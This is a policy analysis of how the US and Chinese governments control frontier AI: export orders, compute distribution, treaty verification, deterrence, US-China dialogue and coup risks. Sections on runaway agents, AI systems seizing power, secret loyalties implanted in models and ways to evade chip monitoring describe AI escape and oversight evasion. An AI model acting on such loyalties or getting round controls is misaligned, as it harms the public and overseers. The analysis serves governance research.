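This is a fair description of the government's influence over the leading developers. But an ordinary licensing system also has published criteria and a way to appeal, and it does not depend on one company's fear of being treated as another was. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of government interventions, made without clear rules, in individual companies. A developer willing to go to court might find that the government has less power than it seems to have.

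The legal basis for the June order was weak. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it immediately needs a licence for a particular export. It had used such letters before to block chip sales, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied to all foreigners.

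Using a model over the internet also probably does not count as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. American regulators had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could argue that a foreign developer can use the answers to copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes use it to reconstruct the original source code. If that possibility does not make object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

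In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. Just Security, a legal publication, argued in June that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system not authorized by statute.

Anthropic complied with the letter while it negotiated. A customer sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. An order can therefore be effective even if its legality is doubtful, because a company loses customers from the first day and a court may take months to rule.

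### Pressure from the Pentagon

The Pentagon has had less success changing Anthropic's behaviour by withholding business. In February 2026 the administration labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over its refusal to drop concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. The Pentagon began removing Anthropic's Claude models from its systems and barring their use in defence work. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems soon afterwards.

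Two courts have reached opposite conclusions about the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing military tasks. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

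Anthropic has so far given up Pentagon business to keep its position. A developer with many other customers can afford that, but it could hardly have ignored an order making it illegal to serve foreigners. The government also has reasons to settle. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

Elections can remove legal powers as well as the officials who use them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of advanced models on the export control list. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in 2025, so a year later the Commerce Department had to rely on a more strained reading of the law. Congress could provide clearer authority, and Conner wants it to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, subject to disclosure and court review.

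### How Beijing controls models and chips

Since August 2023, China has required any company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials can stop a chatbot from launching and set rules for what it may output. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, calls this a veto and warns that American vetting could develop into something similar. The rules do not cover a company's internal research, so they give the state less control over training a model than over offering it to the public.

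China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to cooperate with intelligence work, and Chinese companies are much less likely than American ones to win a court case against the government. The state also owns some computing infrastructure through companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom.

The Chinese government's control over chip purchases is clearest with Nvidia's H200. Park reports in *The Great Decoupling* (2026) that by May Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Lenovo, but the deals stalled because Chinese regulators had not cleared them. Beijing did not admit the first chips until August, and most were still waiting in Hong Kong in November.

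Beijing was therefore willing to hold back its own leading developers. It limited a basic input for a whole industry for months, while Washington's order stopped one company's newest products for less than three weeks.

Beijing has to consider what Chinese companies need, and may have let some H200s in as a concession to them. Chinese developers have also rented chips in Southeast Asia, where Chinese customs officials cannot stop deliveries, but Beijing can still give orders to the developers.

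### Data centres in other countries

Governments claim authority over what happens on their territory and over their own companies abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how much computing capacity outside the United States this authority might cover. They searched for data centre projects in 193 countries in 2024 and found 775 projects worth $360 billion in 123 countries, including some that were only planned.

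Richardson and colleagues recorded who operated each project, meaning who ran the building or provided its cloud services. They did not count companies that supplied only money or hardware as operators, but recorded their roles separately, so a French company's data centre full of Nvidia chips would not appear as American in these results. Few projects disclose their computing power, so they used investment as a rough substitute.

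| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, in other countries | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | About 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few of the projects, but those include many of the most expensive. They account for about three-quarters of the investment in projects with a known operator. Their share across all the projects is probably lower, because a well-known American cloud company is easier to identify than a small local one.

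The Chinese figures are much less reliable. They attribute 0% of AI investment to Chinese companies, which cannot be right because the data include projects inside China. Richardson and colleagues warn that China discloses little, and the survey ended before much of the recent construction boom. The survey is better evidence of where each country's companies operate. By investment, American companies were the only identified operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight, mostly in Africa and South Asia.

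Washington keeps some control over foreign data centres run by American companies, even though many governments describe data centres on their own soil as "sovereign" compute. A local operator avoids that risk but probably still needs American chips, and its customers may want American models. Owning the building would not have let a European company keep Fable running in June, because the order applied to Anthropic. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

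### Which countries host training chips

Most governments have no advanced AI data centres to regulate. Lehdonvirta and colleagues checked where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered AI chips in October 2023. They called countries with chips suited to training advanced models the "Compute North", those with older chips better suited to running finished models the "Compute South", and those with no AI chips in the public cloud the "Compute Desert".

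Only 30 countries had any of the chips, counting Hong Kong separately. China had 27 cloud regions (groups of linked data centres) with them and the United States had 22. Together they had almost as many as the rest of the world. But eight of the nine regions offering the H100, then Nvidia's best chip, were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands. Fifteen countries outside the United States and China offered the A100, the previous model, and 13 had only the V100 from 2017.

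A Compute North government could in principle require a safety check before a training run begins. A Compute South government could set conditions for using a finished model. Governments in neither group would have to rely on other powers, such as regulating companies that want to sell to their citizens.

The study counted locations rather than chips and left out private data centres and Google's own chips, so Switzerland and Taiwan ended up in the Compute South. The categories also go out of date quickly. Malaysia was in the Compute South too, with a single region of V100s, but has since become an important place for Chinese companies to rent advanced Nvidia chips.

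### Models already downloaded

Commerce could switch off Fable because every user depended on Anthropic's servers, but it could not do the same to an open-weight model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent Supreme Court decisions also leave the federal government only a narrow legal path to regulating these models.

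The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a joint report on November 20 about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairs warn that the models are already common across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, as the main examples.

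IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes two companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers or signed a contract with them, so officials have no purchases to trace.

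The chairs compare this to the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small American phone companies kept buying after Congress warned about it in 2012. Removing it later cost billions. The comparison probably exaggerates the cost of replacing a model, which doesn't require removing physical equipment. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months. The chairs make a stronger case when they warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

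These models give Beijing influence, but not the kind of control Washington had over Fable. Beijing can stop Alibaba from publishing the next Qwen model, but it cannot shut off the copy of Qwen already on Airbnb's servers or easily learn how Airbnb uses it.

The US government can give orders to Airbnb and to the company that runs Airbnb's servers. The chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open-weight models that could compete on price. A ban on Chinese models would be much harder to enforce against someone running a small one on a personal computer. Running the largest models for millions of people still takes many chips, so governments keep more control over large-scale use than over who has a copy of a model.

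## What the two governments could enforce together

The United States and China could together stop most frontier training, though probably not all of it, if each could check what the other was doing. About 18% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in other countries, and better methods let developers do the same work with fewer chips every year. By early December 2026, the two governments had started a dialogue on AI and promised to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on what its developers may build.

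### How many training runs would fit

Supporters of an agreement between Washington and Beijing often claim that no limit on advanced AI can work without both countries, and that the two together would be enough. One way to test both claims is to count how many large training runs the chips outside an agreement could support.

Take a run of 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume that developers get 40% of that. To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the run needs:

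10²⁷ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 290,000 H100-equivalents

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The table divides them by location and shows how many of these runs would fit at once if someone pooled all the chips in each place.

| Location | Share of compute | H100-equivalents | Runs of 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 14.4 million | 50 |
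| China | 10% | 2 million | 7 |
| All other countries | 18% | 3.6 million | 12 |

In practice, nobody could pool all of these chips, since most are in use for other work. But the stock has also grown. If it has increased 2.6-fold during 2026 and the shares have stayed the same, there are now enough chips outside the two countries for about 32 runs.

### Leaving one country out

An agreement without the United States would leave out most of the chips and the developers of the most capable models, so it could limit very little.

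An agreement without China could cover 90% of the world's compute. But the other 10% is enough for several training runs, and China's government could gather the chips for one of them. A complete ban on chip sales to China would slow it down but not stop it, because Huawei's 2026 output alone would support three runs.

The United States could slow frontier AI development by itself for a while. If American developers stopped, Chinese developers might need about seven months to reach the same level, or longer, since they would have nothing new to copy. China could not do the same, because its developers are behind.

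The first claim therefore holds for a lasting limit on what anyone builds. Narrower rules need less agreement. For example, the European Union can require tests of models sold in Europe, and any government can decide how its own army uses AI.

### Would both together be enough?

The 3.6 million H100-equivalents elsewhere belong to many companies in many countries. To train a model of this size in 100 days, someone would have to gather 290,000 of them at one site, or at a few sites with fast links. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the large data centre in Memphis, they would need about 320 megawatts, which many countries could supply. A developer willing to wait about 290 days could do the same run with 100,000 chips.

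Better training methods would make the task easier each year. Barnett's range for that improvement is 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The next table applies both ends of the range to a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, assuming that the stock of chips outside the two countries stays at 3.6 million.

| | Chips needed, 3-fold a year | Runs that would fit | Chips needed, 60-fold a year | Runs that would fit |
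|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 290,000 | 12 | 290,000 | 12 |
| After one year | 96,000 | 37 | 4,800 | About 750 |
| After two years | 32,000 | 112 | 80 | About 45,000 |

At the faster rate, a university department could afford the run within two years. Progress is unlikely to stay that fast, but even at the slower rate the number of possible runs triples every year. An agreement that set a limit in 2026 and never revised it would soon fail to contain the capabilities it was meant to.

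American ownership of foreign data centres would make enforcement easier. In the survey by Richardson and colleagues, American companies operated projects with 56% of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States, or about three-quarters of the investment in projects whose operator was known. If computing power follows investment, American companies run 2 to 2.7 million of the 3.6 million H100-equivalents abroad. Washington could order those companies to refuse large training runs. The remaining 0.9 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents would have room for three to five such runs instead of twelve.

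This is only a rough guide, because the survey is old and relies on investment figures. An order from Washington also works only while the company controls the building. A host government that badly wanted a model of its own could seize the chips, although it would then have trouble getting spare parts and replacements.

The second claim is nearly right about today's chips but wrong about any fixed level of capability. The two governments would need cooperation from the few other countries with large data centres, and more of it each year.

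The two governments would also have to find nearly all the chips within their own borders, since even 1% of the world's stock could complete the training run in 145 days. A limit on training would not affect the capable models that people have already downloaded.

### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, believes that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a draft treaty that a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce.

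The draft is far stricter than a limit of 10²⁷ operations:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Allowed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if the developer declares it and accepts monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a registered and monitored facility |

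The ban starts at about a twentieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, a model from 2023. The draft would freeze AI development but let people keep using existing models.

Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, so the registration rule would cover small companies and universities but not home computers. That threshold also fits the training limits, because 16 H100s at 40% utilization take about 18 days to do 10²² operations and five years to do 10²⁴. Someone who stayed just below the registration limit could train small models in private but could not get near the banned scale with today's methods.

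The limits on chips would steadily lose their effect as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 3-fold a year, then after five years the same 16 chips could do what once took 243 times as many. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that would make training much more efficient or move AI closer to superintelligence. This is the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, since a government looking for forbidden work would have to interview scientists, protect whistleblowers and watch what people publish.

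Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a registered data centre and check how the chips were used. They could also demand to visit a site where they had evidence of undeclared chips.

Non-members are a much bigger problem for this draft than for a looser agreement. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes only 290 H100s for 100 days, so the 3.6 million H100-equivalents outside the two countries could handle more than 12,000 such runs at once. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the coalition would invite every country to join, and would stop selling chips and chipmaking machines to those that refused. If a country still seemed to be building superintelligence, members could take "protective actions", which might go as far as sabotage or armed force.

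Those threats might work against a small country, but carrying them out against Russia would be too dangerous because of its nuclear arsenal. The coalition could probably rely on refusing to sell Russia chips, at least until a dangerous model needed very few.

Scher and colleagues think the treaty they wrote would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time. They concede that the political will did not exist and that changes in AI could make the treaty less effective.

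### Finding the chips

*Verification* means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. To verify a limit on training, inspectors would have to find the chips and then find out what they were doing.

Each government could begin by declaring its large data centres. The other could check the list against satellite images, electricity use and sales records, which Epoch AI uses to study sites such as Huawei's in Inner Mongolia. New chips would be easier to track than old ones because inspectors could record their serial numbers before they left the packaging plants in Taiwan. China's own chip factories would need inspectors too.

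Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed checking chips at random. If a government secretly diverted 290,000 chips from a register of 20 million (about 1.5%), an inspector who asked to see 300 random chips would have a 99% chance of picking at least one of the diverted ones. Countries could therefore check a large stock of chips with few visits, as long as they responded firmly when a chip was missing.

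Random checks work only for chips on the register. They would miss China's smuggled chips, which at the end of 2025 were enough for two of the runs in the example, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Registering them would require Beijing to admit how many it had and their owners to trust that Washington would not take them away.

A chip can also help verify its own location. A trusted server sends it a question, and the chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the question being sent, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia had not moved to Beijing, but not which building in Kuala Lumpur it was in. Nvidia built similar software in late 2025 and made it optional. An owner who wanted to hide a chip's location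 would leave the software switched off, and the missing replies would be suspicious but would not prove that the chip had moved.

### Checking what the chips do

Even registered chips might be training a banned model instead of answering customers' questions, and a satellite cannot tell the difference.

Shavit suggested a way for developers to show what they trained. During training, each chip occasionally records a short fingerprint of the model's weights, and the developer keeps full copies from the same moments. The developer later gives inspectors those copies and a description of the data and methods. The inspectors choose one short stretch of training, repeat it on their own computers and check whether they get the same weights. If the developer lied about the data or the amount of training, the results should differ.

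The method currently has three gaps. First, large training runs do not repeat exactly, because tiny rounding differences add up, so inspectors would have to decide how much mismatch to accept. Second, inspectors would need to handle the developer's weights and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. They could do this in a secure facility that both countries trusted, but neither country has built one. Third, ordinary AI chips do not record trustworthy fingerprints of this kind.

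Newer training methods make it even harder to tell training from ordinary use. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a problem many times and its developer strengthens whatever worked. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which looks much like answering customers' questions. Inspectors could limit how fast data moves between groups of chips, since training usually needs faster links than answering questions does. But reinforcement learning can use slower links than older training methods, and distributed training further reduces the need for fast links.

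Designers could also build enforcement into the chips. A chip might stop working after a certain number of operations unless it received a new signed licence, or connect at full speed only to a fixed set of other chips. Inspectors would then not need to be on site all the time.

A government with physical possession of the chips could attack these features for years, using well-equipped laboratories and perhaps AI. China would also distrust American-made features. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. The two countries would have to design the features together, or China would have to use its own and the United States would have to trust them.

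The rapid growth in chips helps a little. If the world's stock keeps increasing 2.6-fold a year, a feature built into every new chip would be in 62% of the world's computing power after one year and 85% after two. But the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would still be enough for 69 runs of 10²⁷ operations, so inspectors would have to watch these older chips in other ways until they wore out.

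Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), recommend combining several methods, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If each method had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, six methods would all miss it less than 2% of the time. The chances would not be independent, however, because a state hiding a project would plan for all six. Baker and colleagues also warn that many of the technical tools do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

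The two governments could start by exchanging lists of their largest data centres and allowing visits to count chips, which would take no new technology. This would be enough to detect a very large new project, but it would not show that a training run had stayed under a limit.

### Deterrence without an agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed another approach. They argue that states can prevent one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that attempts it. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction".

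A state would have good reason to stop a rival's project to build superintelligence before it succeeded, because the rival might gain overwhelming military power, or lose control of the AI, in which case everyone could suffer. The state might first spy on the project, then secretly sabotage the training run, perhaps through an insider or a cyberattack. It might then openly attack the data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre itself. A government that expected this would have less reason to start such a project.

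The concentration of computing power makes the idea plausible. The largest sites are in plain view, so a rival does not have to find a secret laboratory. Colossus 2 alone could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in less than four weeks. It relies on turbines and cooling equipment that stand in the open, and a missile or a well-placed bug could stop them.

Hendrycks and his co-authors say this situation already exists, whether or not governments acknowledge it. They want states to make it safer by explaining which actions would provoke which responses, building large data centres away from cities, and allowing some inspection so that nobody attacks by mistake. They also oppose a crash American programme to build superintelligence, because China would notice it and might sabotage it.

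Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival would not know when to act. Satellites can count cooling towers but cannot detect that researchers have found a method that makes their chips ten times as useful. A government might strike far too late, or attack a project that was no threat. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not require certainty. AI companies employ thousands of people and have leaked before, and a government that thinks it might get caught has reason to be careful. This reply is more convincing for today's AI companies than for a small, guarded military project.

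Sabotage may also achieve little, because a developer can keep copies of its weights in many places and restart training elsewhere. Destroying Colossus 2 would remove about a million H100-equivalents, but the United States had access to more than 14 million. China would have to keep attacking new sites, while the United States could do the same damage to China with far fewer attacks, so the American threat is much stronger. China might still deter the United States, since the American project could lose its lead after a delay of even several months, but each attack would risk war with a stronger power.

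MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state would strike first, at a data center on a nuclear power's territory, because of something that had not happened yet. Leaders might decide that this was too dangerous and let the project continue, or they might strike early, before the other side could move its computers underground. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that states would use cyberattacks and covert sabotage long before bombs, and that an escalation ladder known to both sides would give them time to stop.

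Distributed training would undermine deterrence by removing the few large targets it depends on. For now, deterrence has an advantage over a treaty because neither government has to sign anything. The inspections and warnings that would make deterrence less likely to start a war are also the ones a treaty would need.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. The Beijing summit in May mostly concerned trade and set up two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The two governments had discussed AI before, including at a meeting of officials in Geneva in May 2024, but this year they made it part of their economic negotiations.

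On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) gives the American account, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence after the trade topics. Before the meeting, Bessent told Axios that he wanted to discuss shared risks and expected to cover both open-weight and closed models (凤凰网, *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”*, 2026). Afterwards, he described plans for an emergency hotline and named runaway AI agents as a main concern, 何 reports.

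Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, including a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House said both countries had agreed to use his term, but China's list does not use it.

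The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis and could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese power stations, Beijing might think that Washington had ordered the attack. A quick, believable warning would help. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. A government also has reasons to stay quiet about an accident that reveals a secret project or makes one of its companies look careless.

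In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue should let the two sides compare how they test advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that in September Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence and would not allow it.

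Bessent said that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than Xi's November 2024 statement with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains no such agreement. In that account, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but he did not mention armies. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector cannot see whether an officer considered a target or just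 approved the computer's recommendation.

### Has the dialogue met?

The two governments have held the AI dialogue at least once, if the New York talks count. Those talks took place several days before the leaders formally established the dialogue, but China's commerce ministry called them the first dialogue on AI between He and Bessent under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

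The next exchange was due "in November" according to the Chinese text and "by November" according to the American one. Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the leaders discussed AI there. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a longer Chinese account, reports that Trump named superintelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. It mentions no separate session of officials or experts on AI, and Bessent did not describe one when he returned. If the leaders' conversation was the November exchange, the dialogue has yet to hold a meeting devoted to AI.

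Putting Bessent and He in charge has advantages because they meet often and can trade progress on AI for progress on other issues. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), says that farm trade is easier to settle than AI or chip controls and that early success there could build trust. But trade negotiators are not experts in testing models, and a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could delay discussion of runaway agents. Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, but the talks went ahead.

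The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. In September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, although Beijing was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). When a reporter asked in November about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries, a ministry spokeswoman replied that nobody should form closed and exclusive groups, according to 第一财经's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). A treaty that began with two countries and punished those who stayed out would be hard to reconcile with that position, unless Beijing made an exception for a group it helped to lead.

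Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Calls to slow down

The strongest pressure for limits has come from inside the American AI industry. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. Governments that decided to slow down would first need verification tools that Baker and colleagues say are missing or untested.

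Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei set out what American legislation might contain. Leading developers would have to assess the risks of their models, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block a dangerous training run. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

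The United States could impose one such wait without China's agreement and still be ahead, because 60 to 90 days is well within its average lead of seven months. Three such waits would take six to nine months and might use up the whole lead if Chinese developers kept moving at their usual speed. They would probably slow down somewhat, with fewer new American models to learn from. Even so, a rule that applied to every new generation of models would eventually need a similar rule in China.

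David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was seeking rules that would favor it over its competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because large developers can pay for evaluators and withstand delays more easily than small ones can. But it does not explain why so many employees signed the letter, since most of them would gain little from rules that favor their employer.

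Neither government has accepted the case for a slowdown. In mid-September the Trump administration rejected the industry's calls to slow down because it saw itself in a close race with China. That same week, China's foreign ministry also dismissed the calls and warned against spreading panic. Chinese officials also have reason to be suspicious, since a slowdown agreed in 2026 could leave the United States with about seven times China's computing power. Beijing might therefore sign only an agreement that lets China catch up in some respects, perhaps by buying more chips under inspection, and Washington has spent four years trying to prevent that.

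## How states holding this capacity could be captured

Any agreement between the United States and China depends on who controls the two governments. The concentration of computing power that might let these two states govern advanced AI also gives groups more reason to seize control of them. A group that took over the US government could give orders to the companies that own most of the world's AI compute, and a group that took over China's could direct the world's largest manufacturing industry.

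Concentration can also reinforce itself. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, finds that concentration rises upstream, from the models to the inputs they depend on. It cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company the means and the motive to gain political power, which the company can then use to protect its market position.

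*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow. Someone who predicts one has to explain how concentrated influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. The two main explanations are that a small group of people could use AI to replace everyone who might have stopped them, and that AI systems could take power for themselves.

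### Why rulers need other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy going. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt one, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

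Advanced AI could replace soldiers and workers who might refuse to support a coup with systems that obey one person. This could start without anyone planning a coup. An army under pressure from a rival might buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority when they conflict. Partial automation could be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. Strikes would be less effective if AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could also replace the people who had supported the coup.

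AI could also have *secret loyalties*, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought considers executives at leading AI companies the most likely to create them, because they control the systems that will help build the next generation of models. A loyalty in a company's internal models could pass to later models, and eventually to those used by the government and the army.

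The third danger is exclusive access. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as top human experts. If only a few executives or officials could use them, nobody else would have comparable help to work out what those few people were doing. Rising costs are already reducing the number of companies that can compete, and a government might merge the remaining ones for security reasons.

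These risks all require AI far more capable than the models of April 2025, when Forethought published its analysis. Singular and secret loyalties also matter much less if governments and armies do not rely on AI. Exclusive access could be dangerous sooner, since a leader could use it for political strategy or propaganda even while soldiers were still human.

Forethought argues that a successful coup in the country leading in AI could ultimately give its leaders control over the rest of the world. This further step would be difficult. The United States produces far less than half of the world's output and depends on allies to make its chips. These allies might stop supplying a government that had seized power illegally, unless it could threaten them or they feared China more.

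### American checks that depend on refusal

A president who wanted to stay in power illegally would face courts, Congress, 50 state governments and armed forces whose members swear to support the Constitution. Most of these checks work only if people refuse illegal orders. A judge can rule against the government, but somebody has to carry out the ruling. If AI did that work, its designers would have to decide in advance what it should do when the president and the courts disagreed. As commander-in-chief, the president has a respectable reason to ask for systems that obey him.

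Developers can already give officials up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners get it. That gives the government time to test for dangers, but it also means that few people outside the company and the executive branch can use the model during that time. Thirty days is a short head start now, but it would be a much larger one if AI were making years of progress in months.

Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* points out that the only agencies able to check models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also has enormous leverage over the companies that build those models. A president who had asked for such a loyalty would be in charge of the people looking for it. Congress could reduce this problem by hiring its own technical staff or giving independent auditors access to the models.

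The companies are also a check on the government, but it is unclear how much of this power they should have. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andy Hall recalls that when Anthropic refused to give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic's refusal may have prevented an abuse, but nobody elected its managers to decide what an army may do. Forethought prefers a contract that lets both the company and the government veto especially dangerous uses.

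### The party and the army in China

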